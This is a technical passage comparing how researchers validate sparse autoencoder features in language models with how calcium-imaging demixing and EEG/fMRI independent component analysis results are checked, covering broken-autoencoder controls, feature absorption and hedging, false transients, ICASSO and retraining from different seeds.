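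One possible reason for SCR's reversal is that a perfect dictionary uses only one latent for a single unwanted feature. Removing 500 latents then also removes 499 others, some of which the classifier may need. This wouldn't explain why TPP fails when only 10 are removed. Chanin suggests that TPP may be measuring how the autoencoder mixes features it has learned with features it lacks the capacity to learn.

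Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it recognizes a concept, did better. On synthetic data, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features that the autoencoders had room to learn. But its scores can saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on these features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

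The most reliable version on real models was sae-probes, which uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation. Its scores rose steadily during training and separated four very different autoencoders well. They separated four similar ones, each trained from three seeds, less well. Differences between the designs accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores, and the rest came from the training seed and when the scores were measured.

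### Broken autoencoders as controls

Chanin also ran the six tests on two deliberately damaged copies of a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One copy had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent was active at the right times but wrote the wrong direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents about the same. The remaining two tests in the table are automated interpretation and RAVEL. Automated interpretation is the describe-and-predict test that O'Neill and colleagues also used. RAVEL measures whether one fact about something, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing others.

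| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three tests depend only on when latents are active, so shuffling the directions doesn't change their scores. A researcher who plans to edit a network by adding or removing latents therefore can't rely on a good probing score. RAVEL and SCR clearly detect the damage, though SCR ranks working autoencoders poorly. TPP's drop is less clear, because the original autoencoder's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029.

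Autoencoders with random weights score about 0.745 on both probing tests, so a score of 0.75 is almost no evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything. These controls had no training beyond the choice of a threshold, but the partly random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues trained came much closer to ordinary autoencoders.

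## Calcium imaging: signals that leak between overlapping cells

In a calcium imaging video, each neuron has a position and an outline, so an experimenter can often look at a doubtful frame and see which cell lit up. Researchers have used such checks to count how often demixing programs assign one cell's activity to another. Sparse autoencoders make related mistakes, but these are harder to spot because a feature has no outline.

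### From film to cells

The fluorescent indicator in a neuron responds to calcium, which rises when the cell fires, and can glow for seconds after a single spike. Benisty, Song and colleagues (2022) write in *Data Processing of Functional Optical Microscopy for Neuroscience* that early experiments labelled few cells, so researchers could outline each one and average its pixels. Denser labelling made the outlines overlap, so averaging mixed signals from different cells.

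The most widespread remedy is constrained non-negative matrix factorization (CNMF), developed by Pnevmatikakis and colleagues. *maskNMF* writes the model as

$$Y = AC + B + E,$$

where $Y$ is the film, $A$ and $C$ are the footprints and time courses (the $W$ and $H$ of earlier sections), $B$ is background light and $E$ is noise. CNMF adds three things to plain NMF:

- **Locality.** A footprint may include only pixels in a small patch around the cell's suspected centre.
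- **Calcium decay.** The glow fades at a fixed rate unless the cell fires again, so $c_t = \gamma c_{t-1} + s_t$ with $s_t \geq 0$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, one spike gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A drop from 1 to 0.2 in one frame would need $s_t = -0.7$, which the model forbids.
- **Background.** In the simplest version, one extra pattern with its own time course covers the light from out-of-focus cells and fibres.

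The program starts from small spots whose pixels brighten together. It then alternates between fitting the time courses with the footprints fixed and refitting the footprints with the time courses fixed. The result depends on the path the fitting takes. To save time, Friedrich, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-scale approaches for high-speed imaging and analysis of large neural populations*, ran the first 30 rounds on a film in which they had averaged blocks of 30 frames. When they also averaged neighbouring pixels, the program ended with a better fit to the full film, so without that step it had been stopping at a worse local minimum.

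Locality can resolve ambiguities that plain NMF leaves open. In the three-pixel movie where neuron A never fires without B, plain NMF could return any footprint for A between $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,2)$. If A's patch excludes pixel 2, only the true footprint, $(1,0,1)$, remains.

### What an omitted neighbour does

Suppose the program has found A but missed B. For each frame $y$, least squares estimates A's activity as

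$$\hat c_A = \frac{a\cdot y}{a\cdot a}.$$

When only B fires, with strength 1, the frame is $(0,1,1)$ and the estimate for A is 1/2. A's trace therefore shows a transient (a brief rise in brightness) half the size of a real one, even though A was silent. Fitting both footprints to the same frame gives the correct estimates, 0 for A and 1 for B.

Including the neighbour doesn't help if its footprint is wrong. If the program records B's footprint as $(0,1,0)$, missing the shared pixel, the estimate for A is still 1/2.

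In general, A picks up a share $a\cdot b/a\cdot a$ of an omitted neighbour's activity. This share is 0.2 for two cells of 100 equally bright pixels with 20 in common, so a neighbour's transient five times as bright as A's own will produce a false transient in A as large as a real one. Raising the detection threshold removes small false transients, but also small real ones.

Other sources leak into a neuron's trace in the same way. *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Bao, Redington and colleagues, 2022) shows a trace with four labelled transients, only one from the neuron itself. The others came from a passing dendrite, a background fluctuation and a neighbouring neuron, and in the trace alone they looked much like the real one.

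*Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging* (Gauthier, Koay et al., 2022) found that popular programs often misattributed 10–20% of transients. These errors affected results about place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. In one data set, removing the contamination reduced the number of place cells detected by 15% and moved 19% of the place fields by more than 10 cm.

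How much signal leaks between overlapping cells depends on how the program outlined them. *DeepCINAC* describes a test on a crowded field of view in the developing hippocampus. With outlines from the program CaImAn, 426 transients in 23 cells were probably due to an overlapping neighbour. With outlines from another program, Suite2p, there were 2,718 such transients in 101 cells in the same field of view. CaImAn correctly rejected 93% of the 426 transients found with its outlines.

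### Checking a transient against the frames

To decide whether a transient is real, we can compare the frame at that moment with the cell's footprint. When only A fires, the frame is $(1,0,1)$ and its correlation with A's footprint is 1. When only B fires, A's trace still rises, but the correlation is −0.5. When both fire, the correlation is 0.5, and the transient in A's trace is partly real.

Bao and colleagues had a person check each candidate transient by eye. The labeller watched the film from 20 frames before the transient to 20 frames after, and looked at the average image with the outlines of the cell and its neighbours drawn on top. *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3* automates the comparison with a "fitness trace", the correlation between a cell's footprint and the film at every frame. A transient must appear in both the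 fitness trace and the ordinary one. *Network instability dynamics drive a transient bursting period in the developing hippocampus* uses a template of how each cell looks when active, typically a ring because the indicator stays out of the nucleus.

A second test uses the residual, which is what remains of the frame after subtracting the fitted cell. For B's frame, the residual is $(0,1,1) - \tfrac12(1,0,1) = (-\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12)$, and its brightest pixel is outside A. After a true transient, the residual should be noise, with no relation between neighbouring pixels. Gauthier and colleagues tested for such relations statistically. Their correction method, SEUDO, fits each frame with the cell's footprint plus a set of small blobs that can take up light from unknown sources. The trace keeps only the part of the signal that the footprint fits better than the blobs do.

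Residuals can also reveal missing cells. *CaImAn an open source tool for scalable calcium imaging data analysis* (Giovannucci, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the program that processes a film as it arrives. It keeps recent residual frames, looks for bright spots in them and tests each spot as a possible new neuron.

Checking a whole component is much weaker than checking each transient. CaImAn averages the frames in which a component is active but known overlapping components are not, and rejects the component if the correlation between this average and its footprint is too low, for example below 0.5. Suppose one fifth of A's transients come from an undetected B of equal brightness. The average frame is then $(0.8, 0.2, 1)$, which has a correlation of 0.97 with A's footprint, so A passes despite the false transients.

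### Split, merged and spurious cells

We have to give CNMF a rough number of cells to look for. If we allow only one component in the three-pixel movie, and A and B fire equally often, the best fit is the merged pattern $(1,1,2)$. If we allow three, CNMF can split A into $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ with identical time courses and still reproduce the movie exactly. An extra component may also fit noise.

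CaImAn divides a large film into overlapping patches and looks for the same number of cells in each. Neurons aren't spread evenly, so this can produce many spurious components, which the program then tries to filter out by shape, signal strength and the average-frame test. It also merges components from neighbouring patches that correspond to the same neuron. Similar time courses are good evidence for a merge only when the footprints fit together as one cell, because different neurons can fire together.

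Demixing can also fail when resolution is low. When Friedrich and colleagues estimated footprints from a film with enlarged pixels, one neuron's trace clearly contained activity from its neighbour. The traces stayed close to the originals when they took the footprints from the sharp film first and used the coarse film only for the time courses. Knowing the correct footprints can therefore make up for much of the lost detail.

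### What the programs are compared with

Human judgement is the usual standard for locating cells. Giovannucci and colleagues had three or four people mark the active neurons in each of nine films from mice, then discuss their differences and agree on a consensus. Individual labellers' F1 scores against the consensus ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. In one film with 257 consensus neurons, one person had marked 471 and another 326. These scores are inflated because the labellers had helped to make the consensus. When each labeller was compared with the combined choices of the others instead, the average was 0.82. CaImAn's average against the consensus was lower, at about 0.75, partly because it also picks up active structures that aren't cell bodies.

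A simulator avoids the need for labellers. NAOMi (Neural Anatomy and Optical Microscopy) simulates a block of brain tissue, the microscope and the noise, and outputs a film with the true activity of every neuron. Bao and colleagues simulated cubes of tissue 100 micrometres wide with 200 neurons in each. Only 18 to 55 neurons per cube were large, bright and active enough in the film to count as targets. Their method detected transients more accurately than its competitors, including CNMF, both on these films and on real ones that people had labelled. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because the simulated ground truth doesn't depend on the labellers' judgment.

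Simulations can also test a method's assumptions. CNMF treats activity as a rise in brightness. *Calcium Imaging and the Curse of Negativity* used NAOMi to simulate neurons that fire steadily except for pauses of up to five seconds, to see how analysis programs handle them.

The most direct check for leaks is to record from an imaged cell with an electrode, since a transient without a spike must have come from elsewhere. Such recordings have mainly exposed the opposite error, in which the cell spikes but imaging shows no transient. Benisty and colleagues cite one comparison in which imaging missed 70–80% of single spikes. *Plateau depolarizations in spontaneously active neurons detected by calcium or voltage imaging* describes an experiment that ruled out leaks by filling only one neuron at a time with dye. The calcium signal followed the electrical one well in only two of eight neurons.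 Even perfect demixing would therefore not give a perfect record of firing.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for similar faults using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known for every token. They compared the autoencoders' latents against a standard, a simple classifier trained on the language model's activations.

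In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, researchers found a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They count this as feature splitting if a classifier's F1 rises by more than 0.03 when it is given one more latent. The two halves of a split neuron brighten together, but these two latents are active on different tokens, so a search for similar time courses wouldn't find them. This kind of split also isn't clearly an error, because separate latents for lowercase and capital letters may be useful, whereas cutting a neuron in two is wrong whatever the experimenter wants to know.

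Feature absorption is more serious. In another of these autoencoders, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short". Instead, latent 1085 activates, as it does on other forms of the word. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's "S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributes a similar amount along the "S" direction.

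Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first took out the latent's "S" part, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was using information about the letter that didn't show up in the latent that seemed to represent it.

The cause is the same as in the dog-breed example. In a calcium film, the equivalent of absorption would be a footprint for A that includes B's light, and a trace for B that goes blank whenever A fires. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

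### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features together. In one of their examples, two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, share a single latent. Feature $f_1$ occurs alone in 30% of samples and with $f_2$ in 10%, and $f_2$ never occurs alone. The mean squared error is 0.10 if the latent points along $f_1$, but 0.07 if it points along $0.96f_1 + 0.29f_2$. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing here, because the latent is active on the same samples either way.

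This resembles the merged pattern $(1,1,2)$, though the conditions differ. Neurons that share pixels can merge even if they fire independently. In the toy model, perpendicular features merged only if their activity was correlated. When the features were independent, the latent learned $f_1$ correctly. A negative correlation made the latent include some of $f_2$ with a minus sign.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. The difference was highest for narrow autoencoders and was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the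 widest they tried. In one case, a new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of that direction represented "rel", an attribute used to link style sheets.

Random directions may be too weak a control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and learned latents tend to lie along the high-variance ones. Ordinary drift during training probably follows those directions too, so some of the measured shift might occur without hedging. A stricter test would use directions from an unrelated set of learned latents as the control.

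Width alone therefore can't solve the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but each of their small groups of latents acts as a narrow autoencoder and so hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved sparse probing, splitting and TPP scores over a standard autoencoder and an ordinary Matryoshka one. The probing result is stronger evidence than the TPP result, because TPP scores showed almost no relation to true quality on synthetic data. The weighting makes two opposite errors in the encoder roughly cancel, but a single multiplier can't do this for every feature.

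*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each specific latent can be active only when its assigned general latent is. If a latent for "short" is assigned to the "starts with S" latent, it can't be active on "short" while the "starts with S" latent is inactive. On GPT-2 Small, this method did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and absorption, and found more convincing pairs of general and specific latents. It also left many latents permanently inactive.

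Cao and colleagues show how weak activity can create a false hierarchy. One latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Judged only by when the two were active, the political latent counted as a special case of the time latent. They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with that of a classifier trained to detect the specific concept. This resembles checking a transient against the frame, except that the classifier's labels come from the specific latent's own activity, so errors in that latent carry over into the labels.

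### What locality does for cells

The patch around a neuron is useful because it is based on anatomy, which is independent of the factorization. We know that a cell body is compact and roughly how large it is, and that was enough to separate A from B even though A never fired alone. For "Border Collie" and "dog", we have no comparable knowledge of which units the "Border Collie" direction must exclude. An autoencoder that learns a hierarchy derives that constraint from the same data as its features.

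The frame test is also less powerful when applied to latents. We could subtract every other latent's contribution from an activation and check whether the remainder points in the latent's direction. In imaging, a cell's footprint occupies a small patch, so errors elsewhere in the image don't affect the test. But a latent's direction usually involves most of the layer's units, and the remainder includes the autoencoder's errors on everything else in the input.

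Imaging methods can also use constraints other than position. Benisty and colleagues describe a method called GraFT that ignores where pixels are and links those that behave alike. *Fast and accessible morphology-free functional fluorescence imaging analysis* applies it to blood vessels as well as neurons. Linking units that behave alike might help in a network layer if each feature strongly affects a group of units, but it would help less if each feature weakly affects all of them.

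### Constraints a policy network might offer

Many game-playing agents process images with convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position. Activations in these layers keep a map of the scene, so we can train one dictionary on all positions and treat each position as a separate sample. If every level of a game contains a key and a door, the two features always occur together in whole frames, and their timing can't separate them. When each position is a sample, the features usually occur in different samples, because the key and the door are in different places.

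We could also require a latent's activity to form a compact spot on the map, as CNMF does for cells. This constraint suits a latent that represents a key better than one that represents "the exit is reachable", which may have no location. It is also less reasonable in deeper layers, where each position receives information from a large part of the image, and it can't be applied to fully connected layers, which have no map.

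Continuity in time constrains a policy network's features less than calcium decay constrains neural signals. The calcium indicator's chemistry guarantees that its fluorescence fades slowly, but a policy without memory computes its activations from the current observation alone. Any continuity in those activations comes from the game, so a feature such as "under attack" may switch off instantly.

A penalty on changes could still counter absorption. Let $b$ mean "enemy visible" and $a$ mean "enemy armed", on perpendicular directions and with strength 1 when present. Suppose an enemy appears and later draws a weapon. With the true dictionary, only $a$ changes when the weapon is drawn, by 1. With the absorbed dictionary, the latent for $b$ drops from 1 to 0 and the one for $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ rises from 0 to 1.41, a total change of 2.41. But the absorbed dictionary's sparsity penalty is 0.59 lower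 at every step while the enemy stays armed. If the enemy stays armed for $n$ steps, the true dictionary has the lower total penalty only if the penalty on changes has more than $0.41n$ times the weight of the sparsity penalty. For ten steps, that is over four times the weight, which could suppress features that do come and go quickly. If enemies always arrive and leave armed, the penalty on changes is also lower for the absorbed dictionary.

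## Independent components of EEG and fMRI under resampling

An EEG electrode on the scalp records a weighted sum of signals from many parts of the brain, and from the eyes, heart and muscles. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and several brain networks can contribute to each voxel's signal. Researchers often demix both kinds of recording with independent component analysis, but they rarely have anything like a pipette recording or a cell outline to check the result against. In most of their tests, they therefore repeat the analysis and look for components that reappear.

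### Why runs disagree

The uniqueness theorem for ICA assumes unlimited data that fit the model. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, give three reasons why actual runs disagree. Most algorithms start from a random guess and can stop at different local optima. Real recordings never fit the model exactly, so several solutions may be equally good. Finally, a finite recording gives only an estimate, even when the model is right.

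Some pairs of sources have no single best separation. Groppe, Makeig and Kutas (2009), in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons*, give two examples: a pair of Gaussian signals, and a sine and a cosine wave of the same frequency. Rotating the sine and cosine by any angle gives another such pair, shifted in time, so no rotation is better than any other. The data determine the plane the two sources span, but not the directions within it.

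### ICASSO

Himberg and Hyvärinen first published the ICASSO software in 2003. Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito followed with a journal article, *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization*, in 2004.

1. Run ICA many times, each time from a new random start, on a new bootstrap sample, or both. A bootstrap sample is a data set of the original size drawn from the original with replacement, so some samples appear several times and others not at all.
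2. Pool the components from all runs and compute the absolute correlation $\sigma_{ij}=|r_{ij}|$ between every two of them. The sign doesn't matter because ICA leaves it undetermined.
3. Start with each component in its own cluster and keep merging the two clusters with the highest average similarity, until the chosen number of clusters remains.
4. Score each cluster $C$ by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to all the components outside it, $\bar C$:

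$$I_q(C)=\frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j\in C}\sigma_{ij}-\frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar C|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in\bar C}\sigma_{ij}.$$

A cluster scores 1 if its components are identical and uncorrelated with everything outside it. The user can take the most central member of each tight cluster as the estimate.

Suppose three runs return three components each. One source, A, is well defined, and the other two are Gaussian, so each run returns A and a perpendicular pair at an arbitrary angle in the plane of the Gaussian sources. The first pair lies at 0° and 90°, the second at 20° and 110°, and the third at 40° and 130°. The correlation between two components is the cosine of the angle between them. The three copies of A are identical and uncorrelated with the rest, so their cluster scores 1. The components at 0°, 20° and 40° have an average internal similarity of 0.92 and an average similarity of 0.15 to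 the other six, so their cluster scores the difference, 0.77. The remaining three components also form a cluster that scores 0.77.

That is a high score for an arbitrary pair. It would fall to about 0.58 with many runs at random angles, but it also depends on the number of other components. If each run returned 20 components, the arbitrary pair would score about 0.79, because nearly everything outside each cluster would be uncorrelated with it. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* mentions that earlier brain-imaging studies used a threshold of 0.8. In a decomposition of this size, only scores well above 0.8 are good evidence that a single direction is well defined.

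Cluster size matters too. A component that appears in only one run can form a cluster by itself, with an internal similarity of 1 because the formula compares the component with itself. The cluster for a reliable component should contain one member from every run.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the method on two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), the magnetic counterpart of EEG. They reduced the 122 channels to 20 dimensions with PCA and ran ICA 15 times. Of the seven highest-ranked components, two came from eye movements, one from the heartbeat, two from biting and one from a digital watch. The remaining one, ranked fourth, was just as repeatable in further tests, but nobody knew what it was. The ranking picked out known sources, but a repeatable component in a brain recording may not come from the brain.

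### Splitting the recording in half

Groppe and colleagues warn that varying only the random start probably overestimates reliability, because the data are the same each time and every run can find the same chance pattern in the recording. Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same activations from a new seed has the same limitation.

Their alternative runs ICA only three times: on the whole EEG recording, on the odd-numbered trials and on the even-numbered trials. A component from the whole recording counts as reliable if it has a match in each half and the two matches resemble each other. The test compares the time course and the scalp map, which gives the component's strength at each electrode. In one participant with 64 electrodes, 33 of the 64 components passed.

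Checking both the scalp map and the time course of a component matters because one can be stable without the other. When Groppe and colleagues ran ICASSO on the same kind of data, a cluster related to blinks had a stable scalp map but unstable time courses, while the reverse was true of a cluster related to noise at one electrode. Similarly, Nelson and colleagues found that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes in sparse autoencoders.

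To decide how similar two components must be to count as a match, Groppe and colleagues first shuffled the electrode values in each scalp map and tested whether the real maps were more alike than 4,000 shuffled versions. They checked this test on different components from a single run, which should never match. About 6% of the pairs passed, more than 200 times the intended rate, probably because neighbouring electrodes record similar values, which makes any two real maps smoother than shuffled ones. The researchers replaced this test with a comparison against all pairs of components from different runs.

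The way the data are prepared can also make components unstable. One participant's recording gave only 9 reliable components out of 30. The number rose to 25 when Groppe and colleagues subtracted the average of each one-second segment instead of the average of the 100 milliseconds before the stimulus. Most of the original components had a convincing counterpart in the new set, so many of those that failed the first test were probably not spurious.

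A stricter approach is to look for the same component in different people. *Testing independent component patterns by inter-subject or inter-session consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) provides a formal statistical test for this. Two people's recordings share no accidental noise, but differences in head shape and cortical folding can make the same brain source look different in each.

### Spikes and bumps

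Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn that ICA can produce convincing signals from too little data. If 100 channels are recorded at only 100 moments, then unless the data are degenerate, some weighting of the channels cancels the signal at every moment but one, leaving a single spike. ICA searches for signals that are far from Gaussian, and the spike's excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is about 95. Few real sources come close, so the algorithm favors the spike.

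With more samples, the weights can't cancel everything except a chance peak, but they can still exaggerate that peak. Groppe and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of time points should be at least 20 times the square of the number of channels. For 64 channels, this means about 82,000 time points, or five and a half minutes of recording at 250 samples per second. In their data, the share of reliable components kept rising well beyond that.

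Särelä and Vigário describe a worse problem in recordings dominated by slow fluctuations, whose power falls off as 1/f with frequency f. A weighted sum of slow signals is itself slow, so the false sources in these recordings are smooth bumps instead of sharp spikes, and bumps look more like brain activity. They argue that the strict ICA model can't solve this problem and that the analysis needs further assumptions about the data.

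The way we resample determines whether these artifacts show up as unstable. If one moment stands out, random restarts may find the same spike every time. A bootstrap sample omits any given moment about 37% of the time, and the spike disappears when its moment is omitted. But a bump lasts for many moments, and a bootstrap that draws moments individually will almost always include some of them. Drawing whole trials is a better test, because a bump confined to one trial then has about a 37% chance of being left out.

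Reducing the number of dimensions before ICA leaves fewer weights to overfit, which is partly why Himberg and Hyvärinen reduced theirs from 122 to 20. But Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018), in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by Principal Component Analysis*, report that this reduction lowers the quality of the ICA decomposition.

### Choosing the number of components

In fMRI, the number of components, called the model order, also affects which networks appear. Suppose two brain regions of equal size have time courses with a correlation of 0.9. Their shared activity accounts for 95% of the pair's variance, and the difference between them accounts for 5%. If PCA keeps only a few dimensions, it may discard the difference, and ICA then returns both regions as one network in every run. With more dimensions, ICA can separate them in every run, so both results can get a high ICASSO score.

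*Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* treats the components found at low and high model orders as levels of a hierarchy of brain networks. It measures stability by resampling 1,084 people and sets the number of ICASSO clusters equal to the model order. A component's stability is therefore specific to the model order used. The clustering doesn't establish the right number of clusters either. In one of Himberg and Hyvärinen's runs, three standard indices suggested 9, 12 and 21 clusters. Two other indices suggested 2 in every experiment.

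A merged network is not necessarily an error, and neither are separate latents for lowercase and capital letters. But stability at the chosen model order is not enough to support a claim that the brain has a certain number of networks.

### Checking scalp maps against physics

Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, found a check that doesn't rely on repetition. They compared each component's scalp map with the map of a single current dipole, a tiny source with a positive and a negative end. A small patch of cortex produces almost the same map as a dipole when its neurons are active together. ICA doesn't use the electrode positions, so nothing in the method obviously favours such maps.

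Delorme and colleagues compared 22 decomposition methods on 13 EEG recordings with 71 channels. They counted a component as near-dipolar if a single dipole accounted for at least 90% of the variance in its scalp map. The best method, AMICA, returned an average of 34 such components out of 71, and PCA returned about 3. PCA requires scalp maps to be perpendicular to one another, which tends to produce checkerboard patterns that no single patch of cortex could generate.

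A component can pass the check without isolating a brain source. Sphering, a simple preprocessing step that makes the channels uncorrelated while changing them as little as possible, scored 87%. Each sphering component has a scalp map centred on one electrode, which resembles the map of a dipole directly below that electrode wherever the real sources are. An eye or a muscle can also produce a dipole-like map.

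Delorme and colleagues also report that the methods that made time courses more independent returned more dipole-like maps, with an $r^2$ of 0.96 across 18 methods. They excluded sphering and three ICA methods that reduced dependence less than sphering did, but kept six others that also reduced it less than sphering. Using the 10% criterion and their published averages, $r^2$ is 0.93 for the 18 methods and only 0.02 when the three ICA methods are included. Delorme and colleagues suggest that those three may have failed because their default settings didn't suit the data. The general relationship depends on excluding them, but the contrast between AMICA and PCA doesn't.

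Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues (2014), in *RELICA*, combined the dipole check with bootstrap stability and tested the method on the same recordings plus one that Delorme and colleagues had excluded. A component that passes both tests is a good candidate for a distinct source in the brain or elsewhere in the body. One that is stable but not dipole-like could be power-line interference, a mixture that ICA failed to separate, or part of a group of sources that depend on one another, and stability alone doesn't show which.

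### Independence or sparsity?

In fMRI, researchers usually look for maps that are independent across voxels. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) saw no physical reason why brain activity should have this property. They argued that the two most popular algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work because brain maps are sparse, meaning that each covers few voxels.

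Sparse maps that barely overlap are almost independent. In an image of 10,000 voxels, two independent maps of 200 voxels each should share 4 voxels, so maps with no overlap are only 4 voxels short of what independence predicts. Two independent maps of 5,000 voxels each should share 2,500, so maps of that size with no overlap would be strongly dependent.

Daubechies and colleagues reanalysed recordings of people looking at faces, houses and six other kinds of image. The categories produce heavily overlapping patterns of activity, so the patterns are surely not independent. On the original recordings, Infomax and FastICA each found one component for the task as a whole and none for particular categories. After the researchers spliced together the blocks for each category, Infomax's components identified the category with 89% accuracy and FastICA's with 82%. In simulations where each map had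 a box-shaped active region, the algorithms worked well for small boxes but failed for larger ones, even when the maps were independent.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, blamed the distribution of the simulated data. Active voxels had values around 2 and inactive ones around −1, so the values in a map with a medium or large box had two peaks and a kurtosis close to a Gaussian's. The standard versions of both algorithms assume a distribution with one peak and heavy tails. Calhoun and colleagues generated independent sources with the same distributions as the simulated data and added a very large box, which left few voxels inactive. They also tried ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many source distributions. They measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible) and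 counted anything below 0.1 as good.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Infomax error | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Infomax and FastICA did best on the very large region, the least sparse of the four by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. When almost every voxel is active, subtracting the map's mean, as is usual in fMRI, makes the few inactive voxels stand out, so the map looks sparse. Calhoun and colleagues themselves point out that the choice of zero matters.

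ICA-EBM's success on the medium and large regions is more convincing because those sources don't have heavy tails. It shows that ICA doesn't need sparse sources. But standard Infomax and FastICA do need sources whose distributions have roughly the right shape, as those of sparse maps do, so Daubechies and colleagues had a point about the software most people were using. The new simulations contained only independent sources, so they don't explain why ICA works on brain networks that overlap and depend on one another.

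### Repeatable errors

A component that reappears across different initializations and resampled data is unlikely to be an artifact of one starting point or one sample. But every run shares the algorithm's assumptions, so resampling can't reveal errors they cause.

Infomax made such an error on the large region. Its error averaged 0.92 over 100 simulated data sets and 10 runs, with a reported spread of only 0.0005. With two sources, an error this close to 1 means each component contains both in nearly equal parts, much like the sum and difference that PCA returned for the three-pixel movie. The sum of two sources with two humps each is closer to a single peak than either source is, so the blends fit Infomax's assumption better than the true sources do. Because the sources have the same shape in every sample, Infomax makes the same error in each one.

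*Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* ranked Infomax as the most reliable algorithm by cluster size. On two real data sets, every ICASSO cluster from Infomax had exactly one member per run, while FastICA produced 21 clusters with the wrong number of members on one data set and 6 on the other. Infomax may well be the better choice for those data, but its consistency can't show that, because it was also consistent on the large region.

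Changing the algorithm can reveal errors that resampling misses. A version of Infomax designed for sources with light tails had an error of only 0.03 on the large region. The two versions therefore disagree sharply, which a researcher could see without knowing the true sources. Himberg and Hyvärinen saw a milder case in their MEG recording, where the components related to biting became less reliable when they changed the measure of non-Gaussianity. To tell which version is right, the researcher needs outside evidence, such as the shape of a scalp map.

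## Sparse autoencoders retrained from different random seeds

The simplest form of an ICASSO analysis changes only the random start. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict rule, 42% of the latents were shared, though an EleutherAI blog post on the same work reports 53%. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%.

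The shared latents match too closely to be explained by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it. Some of the unshared latents are also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given this description could tell with 87% accuracy whether the latent was active in a passage. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10.

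Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a match in a given other run, about 1% would lack one in all eight. In fact, about 35% did. Some latents must therefore reappear far more reliably than others, which an average over the dictionary does not show.

### The reappearance probability of a latent

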